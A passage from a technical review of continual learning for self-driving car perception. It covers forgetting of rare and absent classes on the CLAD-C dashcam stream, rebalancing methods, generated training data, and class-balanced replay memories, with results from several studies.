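| MOS | 48.0 | 56.3 | 7.5 points | 11.4 points |
| BECoTTA | 37.8 | 44.5 | 0.2 points | 0.3 points |
| KROMA | 51.3 | 58.3 | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |

CTAOD ended with a good score, but between visits it lost much of what it had learned and had to relearn it. A car using this method would perform worst just after nightfall, before it had readjusted to the dark. BECoTTA forgot almost nothing but learned less. The stability–plasticity dilemma appears here too, with correct labels available throughout.

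As expected, KROMA's score did not drop when conditions returned. The stored adjustments for a condition don't change while the car drives in others, so reloading them must give the same score on the same test images. The experiment therefore tested whether the system could recognise each returning condition, and it did so every time. That success may not carry over to unfamiliar conditions, because the recognising network had trained on 300 frames from the same dataset, with their weather, road and lighting labels. When Tian and colleagues replaced this network with automatic grouping of similar scenes, the average score over ten conditions fell from 61.1% to 41.2%. They tested returning conditions in only one order.

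KROMA scored higher at night, when detection is usually harder, averaging about 65% over the five night drives and 57% over the five daytime ones. The original detector had trained on a night drive, and the daytime drives include heavy snow, fog on a mountain road and a narrow alley, where KROMA scored 22%, the lowest of all eight methods. Laser scanners and radar also supply their own illumination, so these results offer little reassurance about a system that relies on a dashcam. The scores are not broken down by class.

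### Sending selected images to people

Images arrive already labelled only in experiments. Labelling everything a car records would take far too long, so it is more realistic for people to label only a few images that the car selects.

Davalas, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications*, tested a system of this kind. A device in the car runs a small classifier and checks its confidence in each answer. To make this check more informative, the device first alters the image slightly in the direction that should raise the confidence, and flattens the probabilities so that they are not all close to 0 or 1. If the highest probability is still below a threshold, the device stores the image. Once the store is full, it sends the images to a data centre, where a person labels them. The centre retrains the model on these images and older ones, then sends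 the new version back to the car.

Davalas and colleagues simulated this with objects cut out of nuScenes images, in ten classes. The model first trained on 10,832 objects and then received a stream of 53,631. Its plain accuracy on held-out objects from the stream was 69.8% at the start and averaged 75.5% over the run. Accuracy on the original kind of data also rose, from 76.6% to 80.4%, so the model learned the new data without forgetting the old. When the device picked images at random, accuracy on the stream still averaged 74.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came simply from having new labels, and choosing uncertain images added less than one point.

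Another method is to watch the driver and store images when the model and the driver repeatedly disagree. In a simulated test with traffic signs, where the driver was right 95% of the time, accuracy on the stream averaged 69.5% or 65.9%, depending on the retraining method, compared with 71.3% before any adaptation. With images selected for the model's low confidence, accuracy reached 78.6% in the better of two versions.

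The nuScenes results don't show how much the system would help at night or with cyclists. Davalas and colleagues report plain accuracy without separating day from night, and bicycles make up only 2.5% of the stream, against 37% for cars. The system selects images on which the model has low confidence, so if the model is sure that a dark shape is a car, the image stays in the vehicle and nobody corrects a wrong label. The test also began with objects that someone had already cut out, so it left out pedestrians whom a detector fails to notice. A confidence check cannot flag them, because the detector has given no answer to check.

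## Classes that vanish and classes that are rare

A network that trains on the CLAD-C stream can do badly on a class because the class was absent for a while, because it was rare throughout, or because its many pictures showed only a few distinct objects. Pedestrians, for example, are practically absent during a long motorway stretch. Tricycles are rare throughout, with only 221 pictures. Trucks look plentiful, with 6,401 pictures, but 4,541 of these come from motorways, where a car can stay behind the same truck for minutes. At one frame every ten seconds, five minutes behind a truck gives thirty pictures of it.

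An absent class has to be kept from being unlearned, a rare class has to be kept from being crowded out by common ones, and a class with repetitive pictures needs pictures of new objects. One class can have all three problems. Tricycles are rare by day and absent on all three nights, and some of the 221 pictures probably show the same tricycle. The tables of Verwimp and colleagues count pictures, not objects, so the number of distinct tricycles is unknown.

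### How a run of cars erases the cyclist

A classifier computes a score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of class c is

p(c) = exp z(c) / Σ exp z(k),

where the sum runs over all classes k. The usual loss, called cross-entropy, is −ln p(y), where y is the correct class. Written out, this is −z(y) + ln Σ exp z(k). Its derivative with respect to a score is p − 1 for the correct class and simply p for every other class.

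Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its derivative. A picture of a car therefore raises the car score in proportion to 1 − p(car) and lowers the cyclist score in proportion to p(cyclist). Pictures of cyclists raise the cyclist score again, but if they don't appear regularly, the decreases add up. *Dealing with Cross-Task Class Discrimination in Online Continual Learning* (2023) explains the bias of such networks towards recent classes in this way.

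A push on the scores of one picture affects other pictures because the network computes all its scores with the same weights. The last layer multiplies a picture's features, h, by a set of weights for each class and adds a constant, here called the class's offset. According to the update rule in *DLER* (2026), which proposes a replay method for online learning, a training step changes the weights in proportion to h and the offset by a fixed amount. If the step used a car with features h, the cyclist score of a later picture with features h′ has fallen by

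η × p(cyclist) × (h·h′ + 1),

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. In many image networks the features entering the last layer are never negative, so h·h′ isn't either. Every car then lowers the cyclist score of every other picture, and the drop is largest for cyclists whose features resemble those of the car.

A small example shows how quickly this can change an answer. Suppose there are three classes (car, truck and cyclist), only the offsets can change, and the learning rate is 1. The stream contains only cars, in pictures too blurred to favour any class. A clear picture of a cyclist, which the network never trains on, adds 2 to the cyclist score. All offsets start at 0, so each class has a probability of 1/3 on the first batch of cars. That batch raises the car offset by 2/3 and lowers the other two by 1/3 each. On the second batch the probabilities are 0.58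 for car and 0.21 for each of the others, so the next changes are smaller.

| Batches of cars so far | Car offset | Cyclist offset | Clear cyclist: probability of "cyclist" | Clear cyclist: probability of "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 79% | 11% |
| 1 | +0.67 | −0.33 | 67% | 24% |
| 2 | +1.09 | −0.55 | 55% | 38% |
| 3 | +1.37 | −0.69 | 46% | 48% |
| 4 | +1.57 | −0.79 | 39% | 56% |

After three batches, the network classifies the clear cyclist as a car, although every label it received was correct. Real learning rates are much lower. At 0.01, the rate the 2021 challenge winner used, changes to the offsets alone would take a few hundred batches to cause this error. The whole stream has about 2,200 batches of ten, and changes to the other weights speed up the drift.

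The pushes on the cyclist score get weaker as the probability of the cyclist class falls. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) derives the same result for a network's internal features, where the pressure against an old class becomes negligible once the network is confident about the new ones. Clear pictures of cars should therefore do little harm to a network that already recognises cars well, but dark or blurred ones should do more, because the network still assigns some probability to the other classes.

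When cyclists return, the network's error is large, so the correction is large too. In the example, one batch of labelled cyclists after the four batches of cars raises the probability of "cyclist" from 39% to 66%. Accuracy on a returning class can recover quickly, but only after the network has misclassified the first few cyclists and received their labels.

### What fine-tuning did on the real stream

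The fine-tuning baseline on CLAD-C largely fits this account. Verwimp and colleagues found that, at each switch between day and night, the accuracy of each class closely followed how common that class had been in the stream. The baseline's average mean class accuracy is 36.8%, a little over twice the 16.7% that a network would score by always answering "car" and so getting one of the six classes entirely right.

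Adding a memory of 1,000 past samples, used to top up the scarce classes in each batch, raised the score to 53.5%. This also fits the account, since the stored samples supply the missing upward pushes. But we cannot tell from the baseline how much of the loss came from absent classes, because rarity and changing light also lowered accuracy in the same run.

A more direct remedy is to stop pictures of cars from pushing down the scores of absent classes. *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (2022) proposes a loss called ER-ACE. In this loss, the sum in the formula for p includes only the classes in the current batch when a picture is new, and all classes seen so far when it comes from the memory. A new batch of cars and trucks then teaches the network to tell cars from trucks without pushing down the cyclist score.

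The method therefore depends on its memory. If a batch contains only cars, the car's probability is 1 by definition, the loss is −ln 1 = 0, and the network learns nothing from the new pictures. It can learn how a car differs from a cyclist only from the stored pictures.

A memory doesn't guarantee balance either. *DLER* explains that as new classes arrive, a memory of fixed size holds fewer samples of each old class, while the current classes come with all their samples, so the bias returns. CLAD-C avoids this shrinkage because it has the same six classes throughout, but the new images in each batch still contain more of whichever classes are common on the road at the time.

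### How rarity tilts the answer

A rare class is at a disadvantage even in perfectly shuffled data. The upward and downward pushes on an offset cancel when the average probability the network gives a class equals that class's share of the data. A well-trained network therefore has the class frequencies built into its answers. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect for a picture x:

ln [P(car|x) / P(cyclist|x)] = ln [P(x|car) / P(x|cyclist)] + ln [P(car) / P(cyclist)].

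The first term on the right measures how much better the picture fits a typical car than a typical cyclist. The second depends only on how common the two classes are. CLAD-C has 10,288 cars and 1,830 cyclists for training, a ratio of 5.62, so the second term is ln 5.62, or about 1.7. If a picture fits both classes equally well and no others, the network should give "car" a probability of 85%. For cars and tricycles, of which there are only 221, the second term is about 3.8, and "car" gets 98% in the same situation. A picture has to fit a tricycle about 47 times better than a car before "tricycle" becomes the more likely answer.

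This tilt is correct by plain accuracy, because guessing "car" in doubtful cases produces the fewest errors when the road has the same mix of objects as the training data. Mean class accuracy weights all classes equally. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) explain in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* that the best answer is then the class for which the picture is most typical, however common that class is.

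The right tilt for plain accuracy also varies from road to road. The training stream for city streets has 4,541 cars and 2,278 pedestrians, a tilt of 0.7 towards cars. The motorway stream has 4,845 cars and 7 pedestrians, a tilt of 6.5. A network that has adapted fully to motorways would enter the city with a bias suited to roads with almost no pedestrians. Temporary absence is in this sense an extreme form of rarity. When a class disappears completely, the upward and downward pushes on its offset never balance, so the offset keeps falling, though more and more slowly.

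### Correcting the tilt

Since the bias from rarity is an added term, engineers can subtract it. Menon and colleagues train the network as usual, then subtract the logarithm of each class's share from that class's score. On CLAD-C, this is equivalent to adding 1.7 to the cyclist score and 3.8 to the tricycle score while leaving the car score unchanged. If a picture scores 2.0 for car and −1.0 for tricycle, the correction raises the tricycle score to 2.8, above the car score, so the prediction changes.

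In practice, they multiply the correction by a tuned factor τ, because a network's probabilities often don't match how often it is right. They also describe a version that adds the logarithms to the scores during training, which forces the network to separate rare classes from common ones by a wider margin.

An alternative is to divide each class's score by the size of its weights, assuming that common classes have larger weights. Menon and colleagues found that this assumption holds for models trained using gradient descent with momentum, but not for those trained using Adam, another standard procedure. Division also cannot rank a rare class first when its score is negative and another class's is positive, because dividing by a positive number does not change a score's sign.

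Subtracting the logarithms works only if the network's bias matches the class counts. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that it often doesn't, and estimates the bias from the network's own predictions instead. The objection seems especially strong for a stream. The total counts in CLAD-C imply a bias of about 1.5 towards cars over pedestrians. After a long motorway stretch the network's bias could be much larger, so a correction based on those counts would be too small when the car enters the city.

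During training, reweighting multiplies the loss on each picture by a number inversely proportional to how common its class is, so a tricycle counts 47 times as much as a car. With unlimited data, this would optimise mean class accuracy. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that the benefit can fade in deep networks. A large network eventually classifies all its training pictures correctly and with confidence. The loss on each tricycle is then close to zero, so multiplying it by 47 makes little difference. Some common training techniques, including batch normalisation, restored part of the effect.

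A single pass over a stream may end before the benefit of reweighting the loss fades. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 samples each and two with 10 each. With the ordinary loss, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With reweighting, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

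Their mathematical model of this process suggests that, with an ordinary loss, a network learns distinctions among common classes √R times faster than those among rare ones, where R is the ratio of the class sizes. For cars and tricycles, R is 47, so the factor is about 7. The model assumes that the same examples keep coming back and that half the classes are equally common and the other half equally rare. Neither is true of a stream, so this is a rough guide at best.

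Kurniawan and colleagues tried both reweighting and focal loss on CLAD-C during the 2021 challenge. Focal loss multiplies the loss on each picture by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. With γ = 2, a picture keeps 1% of its loss if p is 0.9 and 81% if p is 0.1. Training then concentrates on difficult pictures, whatever their class.

Before these changes, their method scored 62.5% on the validation set. Focal loss raised this to 62.7%, a loss with class-dependent costs to 63.3%, and a combination of focal loss and class weights to 64.0%. These gains are small, and each comes from a single reported score with no measure of variation between runs. Kurniawan and colleagues attribute the combination's gain partly to how it handles easy and hard pictures, but they set γ to 0, which makes the focal factor 1 for every picture and leaves only the class weights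 active.

Those weights came from the current batch, since a learner can't know the final class counts while the stream is running. A class with n pictures in the batch received a weight proportional to (1 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81^n). In a batch of eight trucks and two cars, the formula gives 0.23 for each truck and 0.55 for each car. Cars therefore get more weight whenever trucks outnumber them in a batch, even though cars are the most common class in the stream. This kind of reweighting has no effect on a class with no pictures in the batch, so it can't prevent forgetting during an absence unless a memory supplies the missing pictures.

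### Why a larger weight is no substitute for variety

Reweighting, focal loss and score adjustment cannot show the network what a tricycle looks like at night, because the CLAD-C training pictures include no night-time tricycles. Reweighting makes the daytime tricycles count for more, and focal loss can only emphasise pictures already in the training set. Score adjustment adds the same 3.8 to the tricycle score of every picture, so the network may recognise some more night-time tricycles but will also mistake some night-time cyclists and cars for tricycles.

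Giving every class the same number of pictures doesn't produce equal accuracy. Pukowski and Osmani (2025), in *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, where the classes are equal in size. The networks recognised 95% of the motorcycles but only 51% of the boys. The researchers then gave the harder classes more training pictures. Duplicating existing pictures or blending pairs of them changed little. Adding new pictures from an image generator reduced the accuracy gap between the average easy class and the average hard one from 16.5 to 13.8 percentage points. Choosing the hardest generated pictures, instead of random ones, nearly doubled the reduction.

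That result concerns small photographs of everyday things, but it suggests why a count of 6,401 trucks can be misleading. Pictures of the same object add less information than pictures of different ones. A standard statistical formula equates n related samples to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between the related samples. With a correlation of 0.9, thirty pictures of a truck provide about as much information as 1.1 independent pictures. Class counts don't reflect this overlap, so a method that reweights by count would treat trucks as a well-covered class.

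### What shuffling the stream showed

To measure how much the order of the pictures matters, Graffieti and colleagues gave a learner unlimited memory for past data and trained it on the stream in its original order, with ten pictures per batch. They then shuffled the stream and repeated the experiment. Shuffling raised average mean class accuracy by about 20 points on the CLAD-C driving data and by about 50 points on a version of CORe50, a collection of videos of household objects. Joint training reached about 80% on the driving data.

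They conclude that the similarity of neighbouring frames is a serious obstacle even with unlimited storage. The larger gain on CORe50 fits this explanation, because its videos have about 300 frames of each object per session, while the dashcam frames are ten seconds apart.

Shuffling makes neighbouring pictures less similar, but it also spreads every class and both kinds of light across the stream, so no class disappears for long. The CORe50 version withholds entire classes from some sessions, so ending those absences could explain part of its larger gain. The 20 points therefore reflect the combined effects of repetitive batches, absent classes and long stretches of the same light. Keeping the original order but using only one picture of each object would help to separate these causes, though it would need labels that identify individual objects.

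On the driving data, the method of Graffieti and colleagues, which stored at most 1,000 pictures divided equally among the classes, also beat the unshuffled learner that could keep every picture. They attribute this to the first day and night, which together have an even more uneven mix of classes than the first day alone.

### Generating the missing road users

When training data contains too few cyclists, an image generator might add more. *LTDA-Drive* (Yurt, Ye and colleagues, 2025) did this with KITTI, a well-known set of road scenes. The training images contained 14,357 cars, 2,207 pedestrians and 734 cyclists. The method erases a car from a scene, fills in the background, and draws a cyclist or pedestrian in the same place. A language model that can read images then rejects results in which the new figure doesn't fit its bounding box or faces the wrong way.

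This produced 759 extra images and raised the number of cyclists to 1,509. Yurt and colleagues trained the same detector with and without the extra images. With them, average precision for cyclists of moderate difficulty rose from 38.6% to 48.1% for boxes drawn on the image, and from 9.0% to 12.2% for three-dimensional boxes, which must also have the right distance and size. Pedestrians improved slightly and cars hardly changed.

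The experiment shows that generated cyclists can help, but it does not show that their variety was the reason, because it included no comparison with a detector trained on extra copies of the real cyclists or with a reweighted loss. The three-dimensional score also remained very low.

The choice of what to generate matters too. *DriveDreamer-RSI* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) started with a detector trained on nuScenes that scored 39.8% in mean average precision, the average over all classes. It first used a video generator to recreate almost the entire training set, which doubled the data and raised the score to 41.9%. Among the three rarest classes, motorcycles and construction vehicles gained very little, and precision for bicycles fell.

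A recreated training set has the same class imbalance as the original, so bicycles are still just as rare. Flaws in small generated objects might also have hurt performance, although Yao and colleagues did not test this.

Their own method generates data for the detector's weak points. It finds the 75 scenes where detection is worst and lists up to four classes in each on which the detector performs especially badly. An AI agent then edits similar scenes from the training set by inserting objects or changing the weather, and the generator turns each edited scene into a labelled video. The method then retrains the detector and repeats the process for its new weak points. Three rounds raised the overall score to 46.0%, using about half as many generated frames as the full recreation. Precision improved for all three of the rarest classes.

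These gains may be somewhat larger than they would be on new roads, because Yao and colleagues used the same validation scenes to find the weak points and to measure the improvement. They never edited those scenes for training, however. They show each class's results only in a chart and do not give the bicycle figures in the text.

Generated data can also contain false labels. In a simpler version of the method, where the agent planned all its edits in advance and got no feedback, 117 of 1,248 attempts to insert an object left the target area of the image unchanged but still passed the checks. Each would have trained the detector to label a patch of empty road as a pedestrian or a motorcycle. Letting the agent look at each result and try again reduces this risk, but the detector then depends on the agent noticing its own failures.

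Neither project included tricycles or reported night scenes separately, so neither tested the gap in CLAD-C. Collecting more footage may not close that gap. *ZYT-World* (2026), a report by the ZYT AI Team on a driving simulator, describes a collection of millions of video clips from vehicles on the road. The team deliberately kept more clips of rare weather, night driving and unusual manoeuvres, which lowered the ratio of day to night to about two to one, but pedestrians and tricycles were still rare. A generator trained on such footage would have few examples of tricycles, and probably even fewer at night.

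## Replay: keeping a balanced memory of the past

Replay means storing some past samples with their labels and mixing them into later training batches. This lets a learner reuse its old pictures of tricycles when new ones are hard to get.

*ICCV SSLAD Workshop Competition* reports class-by-class results that suggest where replay could help. The Bologna team fine-tuned a network on the CLAD-C stream without a memory, and by the end it recognised 71% of cyclists, 47% of trucks and no tricycles. By the team's count, the last night had 397 cyclists, 77 trucks and one tricycle. Trucks are the second most common class overall, so it may be enough to keep showing the network a few old ones. Tricycles are rare throughout, so the network would have to see the old ones far more often than they appeared on the road.

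### Choosing what to keep

The memory has room for only 1,000 of the 22,249 objects, and reservoir sampling decides which ones to keep. It maintains a random selection of all the objects seen so far, without needing to know how long the stream will be. Keeping the latest 1,000 instead would leave only objects from the last night.

Suppose the memory has m places. The first m samples fill it. When the nth sample arrives after that, the method draws a random whole number from 1 to n. If the number is m or lower, the new sample replaces the sample in the place with that number. Otherwise, the method discards the new sample.

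For example, a memory with two places might hold samples A and B. When C arrives, the method draws a number from 1 to 3. C enters on a 1 or a 2, a chance of 2/3. A is replaced only on a 1, so its chance of staying is also 2/3. When D arrives, the method draws from 1 to 4, and D enters with a chance of 1/2. A stays in this draw with a chance of 3/4, so its overall chance is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. All four samples are now equally likely to be in the memory. In general, after n samples, each has a chance of m/n of being in a memory with m places.

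If every sample has the same chance of being stored, the memory holds very different numbers of samples from each class. On CLAD-C, each object has a 4.5% chance of ending up in a memory of 1,000. The table uses the class counts in the CLAD paper's appendix to compare this memory with one split equally, where each of the six classes gets about 166 places.

| Class | Objects in the stream | Expected places, in proportion to the stream | Share of the class that 166 places can hold |
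|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 10,288 | 462 | 1.6% |
| Truck | 6,401 | 288 | 2.6% |
| Pedestrian | 2,395 | 108 | 6.9% |
| Cyclist | 1,830 | 82 | 9.1% |
| Tram or bus | 1,114 | 50 | 15% |
| Tricycle | 221 | 10 | 75% |

Ten tricycles is an average, and the actual number would usually be between 7 and 13 by chance. With the Bologna team's lower count of 81 tricycles in the stream, the average would be about 4.

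The split also affects how far replay can correct for rarity. Suppose half of every training batch is new and half comes from the memory. With a proportional memory, old classes no longer vanish, but the network still trains on 47 cars for every tricycle, as it would without replay. With an equal split, cars make up about 31% of the training samples and tricycles about 9%, or fewer than four cars per tricycle. The built-in bias towards "car", which was 3.8 on the logarithmic scale used earlier, falls to about 1.3.

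Verwimp and colleagues used an equal split for their oversampling baseline. It adds samples from memory to each incoming batch until every class has at least 2b/C samples, where b is the number of new samples and C is the number of classes. With b = 10 and C = 6, the minimum is a little over three per class. A batch of eight trucks and two cars would gain one or two cars from memory and three or four samples of each missing class.

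This baseline reached an average mean class accuracy (AMCA) of 53.5%, compared with 36.8% for fine-tuning. But its accuracy still varied with the mix of objects on the road, and the best challenge entry scored 15 points higher.

### The winning method

*Report of Choco Leibniz Team* (Graffieti, Borghi and colleagues, 2021) describes the entry that won the challenge, and Graffieti and colleagues published an extended version in 2022. Both versions train all of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and combine a balanced memory with a safeguard for the final layer.

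The memory has two parts. The main memory has six buffers, one per class, each with room for 100 samples, and it supplies all the samples for replay. The temporary memory collects samples from the current period and uses reservoir sampling within each class to select which ones to keep. At the end of the period, these samples replace randomly chosen ones in the main memory. During a period, the main memory therefore contains only objects from earlier periods, which makes sense because objects from the current period are still arriving.

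The temporary buffers shrink with each period. In period m, each class gets 100/m places: 50 in the second period, 33 in the third and 25 in the fourth. This schedule balances the periods as well as the classes. After the second period, the car buffer holds about 50 cars from each of the first two periods. The 33 cars from the third period then replace a random third of these, which leaves about 33 from each of the three periods. The short first night (1,154 objects) therefore ends up with about as many stored cars as the first day (5,157 objects).

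The team used at most 900 of the 1,000 places it was allowed, because larger buffers tended to make the results worse. Graffieti and colleagues attributed this in 2021 to the shortage of tricycles, of which they counted 82. With 100 places per class, tricycles can make up 82 of 582 stored samples, or 14%. With 166 places per class, the other five classes would still fill their buffers, so the tricycle share would drop to 9%.

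During training, the method splits every ten new samples into two mini-batches and adds five old samples to each. It also gives the network a mirrored copy of every picture. The first period has no old samples to replay, so the network trains on each batch twice.

A technique called CWR ("copy weights with reinit") protects the final layer by storing a second copy of its weights. For classes the network already knows, training in a new period starts from this copy. When the period ends, the method merges the newly trained weights into the copy, in shares that depend on how many examples of each class came before and during the period. If the shares were proportional to these counts, then for a class with 800 earlier examples and 50 new ones, the old weights would make up 94% of the merged result. This limits the damage that a period with few cyclists can do to the part of the network that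 computes the cyclist score.

### What the three best entries stored

The three best entries all used replay but differed in which samples they kept. The AMCA scores are percentages on the test set.

| Team | AMCA | Samples kept in memory | New and old samples per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Bologna | 68.6 | Random ones, with equal space for each class | 5 + 5 |
| BTS Digital, Kazakhstan | 65.5 | Random ones, with odds set by hand | 4 + 6 |
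| Xi'an Jiaotong University | 64.5 | Those the network was least sure of | 10 + 6 |

Kurniawan and colleagues, the third team, scored each new sample by the entropy of the network's prediction and added 0.5 if the prediction was wrong. The five highest-scoring samples in each batch went into the memory. Every 1,000 steps, or whenever the memory was full, the method ran the network on several altered versions of each stored picture and kept the 500 pictures whose predictions varied most. If the network classified a picture as "cyclist" in six versions out of ten and "pedestrian" in the other four, its uncertainty was 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

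This memory stores samples without regard to class. A sampler that accounts for class imbalance later picks six old samples for each batch. Storing samples the network is unsure of may also keep crops that are mislabelled or too dark or blurred for anyone to recognise, because the network is unsure of those too.

Verwimp and colleagues warn that the entries differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, so the ranking doesn't show that equal random storage is the best of the three storage methods. The second team used a different optimizer (the rule that turns the loss into weight changes) and softened its labels. The third added losses that pull pictures of the same class together inside the network, and was the only one of the three to replace the standard ResNet-50 with an improved version.

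Comparisons within the third team's results are a little more informative, because Kurniawan and colleagues added their techniques one at a time. On its own, replay of uncertain samples scored 57.5% on the validation set. Lowering the learning rate in steps during the stream raised this to 59.6%, the largest gain from any single change. The class-weighted losses added only 1.5 points.

They dropped the extra training of the final layer because of overfitting. That training began with balanced replay, which draws stored samples equally from every class, and this step alone lowered the test score from 64.5% to 62.6%. They did not compare their memory with one that gives each class equal space, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the Bologna team's buffers would have worked better for them.

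### What each part of the winning method contributed

The best evidence for a balanced memory on driving data comes from a 2022 ablation by Graffieti and colleagues, who removed or changed one component of their extended method at a time. All scores are percentages on the validation set.

| Version | Plain accuracy | AMCA |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 89.88 | 70.84 |
| No mirrored pictures | 88.97 | 68.83 |
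| No temporary memory | 86.00 | 69.25 |
| Same memory size, not balanced by class | 88.06 | 66.01 |
| No replay | 81.59 | 56.62 |
| Frozen ResNet-50, only the final layer trained | 73.88 | 47.90 |
| Adam optimizer | 74.15 | 33.81 |

Replay with a balanced memory adds 14.2 points of AMCA. About two thirds of that gain (9.4 points) comes from having any memory at all, and balancing the memory adds the other 4.8. Balancing adds only 1.8 points of plain accuracy, as one would expect if most of the gain is in rare classes. The temporary memory raises plain accuracy more than AMCA, so it probably helps common classes most. Graffieti and colleagues report one score per version and no measure of variation between runs, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

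Replay mattered far more on their other benchmark, the uneven version of the CORe50 videos of household objects, where removing it cut AMCA from 69.7% to 26.6%. They suggest that driving data already provides some replay, because familiar classes keep reappearing on the road.

The ablation did not test removing the merged final-layer weights, so their contribution is unknown. In 2021, the team had sorted its components into three levels by their effect on validation accuracy. The merged weights were in the middle level, and the top level held replay, balance, enlarging the images, training the whole network and the choice of optimizer. The second-placed team also tried the merged weights and got worse results.

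The very low score with Adam is probably due to its settings. The second-placed team also used Adam, with a learning rate of 0.0002, and reached 65.5% on the test set. Graffieti and colleagues give no separate rate for their Adam run. If they used 0.01, as they did elsewhere, their rate was 50 times higher, which is enough to wreck a pretrained network.

Graffieti and colleagues also compared their method with about ten existing ones, and it beat the best of them by about ten points. PRS, one of the existing methods, divides its memory among classes and was designed for uneven streams, but it did poorly on the driving data. They think this is because PRS stores samples directly in its main memory, which becomes balanced only after several periods. However, all the existing methods ran with the team's optimizer and learning rate, which may not have suited them.

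Joint training reached about 80% on the same validation set, nine points above the full method. Not all of that gap is due to forgetting, because AMCA includes a test after the first day, when a continual learner has not yet trained on any night data, while joint training has used all six periods. The similarity of neighbouring frames, which the shuffling experiment revealed, may account for some of the rest.

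### Newer work on uneven streams

Later research supports giving each class equal space, though mostly on small photographs of everyday things. In *CARES*, Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues (2026) divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks and allowed a memory of only 100 images, or one per class by the end. When some classes appeared more often than others in the stream, accuracy was 44.7% with a memory filled without regard to class and 52.9% with one that chose images at random but gave each class an equal share.

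The full method also selects images within each class, using a separate pretrained network to pick a set that represents the typical ones without near-duplicates. This brought the score to 54.9%, so equal shares account for about four fifths of the improvement. The same selection without equal shares reached only 46.7%. When the stream was already balanced, equal shares made almost no difference. The test was easier than CLAD-C in one respect, because the network was given the task each image came from and had to choose among only five classes.

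A balanced memory does not guarantee that every class is replayed regularly. In *Beyond Class Marginals*, Dai, Roongjirarat and Ye (2026) simulated a memory with 200 classes, from which each training step drew eight at random. A class returned every 25 steps on average, but the longest gap was 263 steps. They propose shuffling the classes and drawing each one once before reshuffling, which cut the longest gap to 49 steps. In their main experiments, this method raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points over independent random draws.

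Long waits are unlikely with only six classes. If each mini-batch includes five old samples from a balanced memory, about 40% of mini-batches replay no cyclist, but the chance of ten in a row without one is about one in 9,000. The shuffled deck should therefore matter little on CLAD-C. Dai and colleagues found no clear benefit either with a pretrained network and 32 replayed samples per step. They also found that rare classes lost accuracy in some set-ups, and recommend checking every class separately.

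Recent replay studies on driving data mostly concern parts of the system other than perception. *Complementary Learning System Empowers Online Continual Learning of Vehicle Motion Forecasting* (2025) is about predicting where vehicles will go. It adds a second memory, with samples chosen for variety, because reservoir sampling can favour common situations. *H2C* (2025), also on predicting paths, describes the memories of most replay methods as imbalanced.

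In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied planners, which choose the car's path and are given the positions of other road users instead of detecting them. They updated two planners on seven groups of real driving scenes, one group after another, and kept 512 random samples from each completed group for replay. In simulated driving, one planner's score fell from 0.823 to 0.318 without replay and ended at 0.828 with it. The other's fell from 0.528 to 0.378 without replay and to 0.454 with it. When the groups came in reverse order, replay made hardly any difference to the first planner. Replay prevented a collapse in some runs, but none of the update methods made either planner measurably better than before the updates.

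Of the 2026 studies, the one by Davalas and colleagues is closest to driving perception, because its system rehearses old objects cut out of road scenes. However, the system selects new images by confidence rather than to balance the classes. The evidence for a class-balanced memory on dashcam images still comes mainly from the 2021 challenge and the 2022 ablation.

### Energy, overfitting, labels and privacy

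Replay takes extra computing. For every ten new objects, the winning method processes 40 pictures: ten new ones, ten old ones and a mirrored copy of each. Fine-tuning would process only the ten new ones. The total amount of computing is still modest. The Bologna team's older server, with a graphics card from 2017, ran about 5.7 iterations a second once replay had begun. If an iteration is one mini-batch, training on the last five periods of a stream that covers several hours of driving took about ten minutes.

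*Energy-Efficient Continual Learning for Autonomous Driving* compares several methods on CLAD-C by their ratio of accuracy to power. Simple replay had the best ratio. Combining methods reduced forgetting further, but the small gain in accuracy did not justify the extra computing. The ratio gives a point of accuracy the same weight whichever class it comes from, which is hard to defend if the point comes from recognising pedestrians.

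Overfitting is a more serious problem for rare classes. After the first day, 17,092 new objects arrive, and the winning method replays one old sample for each. Its main memory holds fewer than 600 samples, so a tricycle that stays there from the first day to the last comes up about 30 times, while most cars come up once. The network may memorise those tricycles. Mirrored pictures add some variety, and removing them lowered AMCA by two points. The drop in the third team's test score shows that overfitting is a real risk, at least when the final layer is trained further on stored samples. The Bologna team's results are averages over all classes, so they don't show how well its network recognised tricycles it had never seen.

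A balanced memory also depends on labels, which determine the buffer each object goes into. In the challenge, correct labels arrived with the images. A car that relied on its own predictions would mislabel some objects, and these errors would affect the rarest class most. If it mistook 1% of the 10,288 cars for tricycles, 103 cars would join at most 221 real tricycles as candidates for the tricycle buffer. Almost a third of the buffer would then be cars, and each replay would reinforce the mistake. Shanbhag and colleagues tested wrong labels and uneven classes in separate experiments, so their results do not cover the combination.

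Human labelling avoids most such errors but makes privacy harder to protect. In some fields, privacy concerns rule out storing samples. *Learning When to Recur* (2026), which deals with medical images of the eye, rejects balanced memories for this reason. *LibContinual* (2025), which presents a software library for comparing methods, also lists privacy problems among the possible drawbacks of replay.

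Street images are less sensitive than medical ones, and the memory is small. A thousand crops of 64 by 64 pixels take up about 12 megabytes uncompressed, so a car could keep them on board and delete them later. Blurring faces and number plates, as SODA10M does, lowers the privacy risk further, although clothing, place and time can still identify someone. But if people label the crops, the images have to leave the car and be seen by strangers. Zhuang and colleagues' method keeps no past images, but it still needs a label for every new image.

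## Frozen features with a classifier computed exactly

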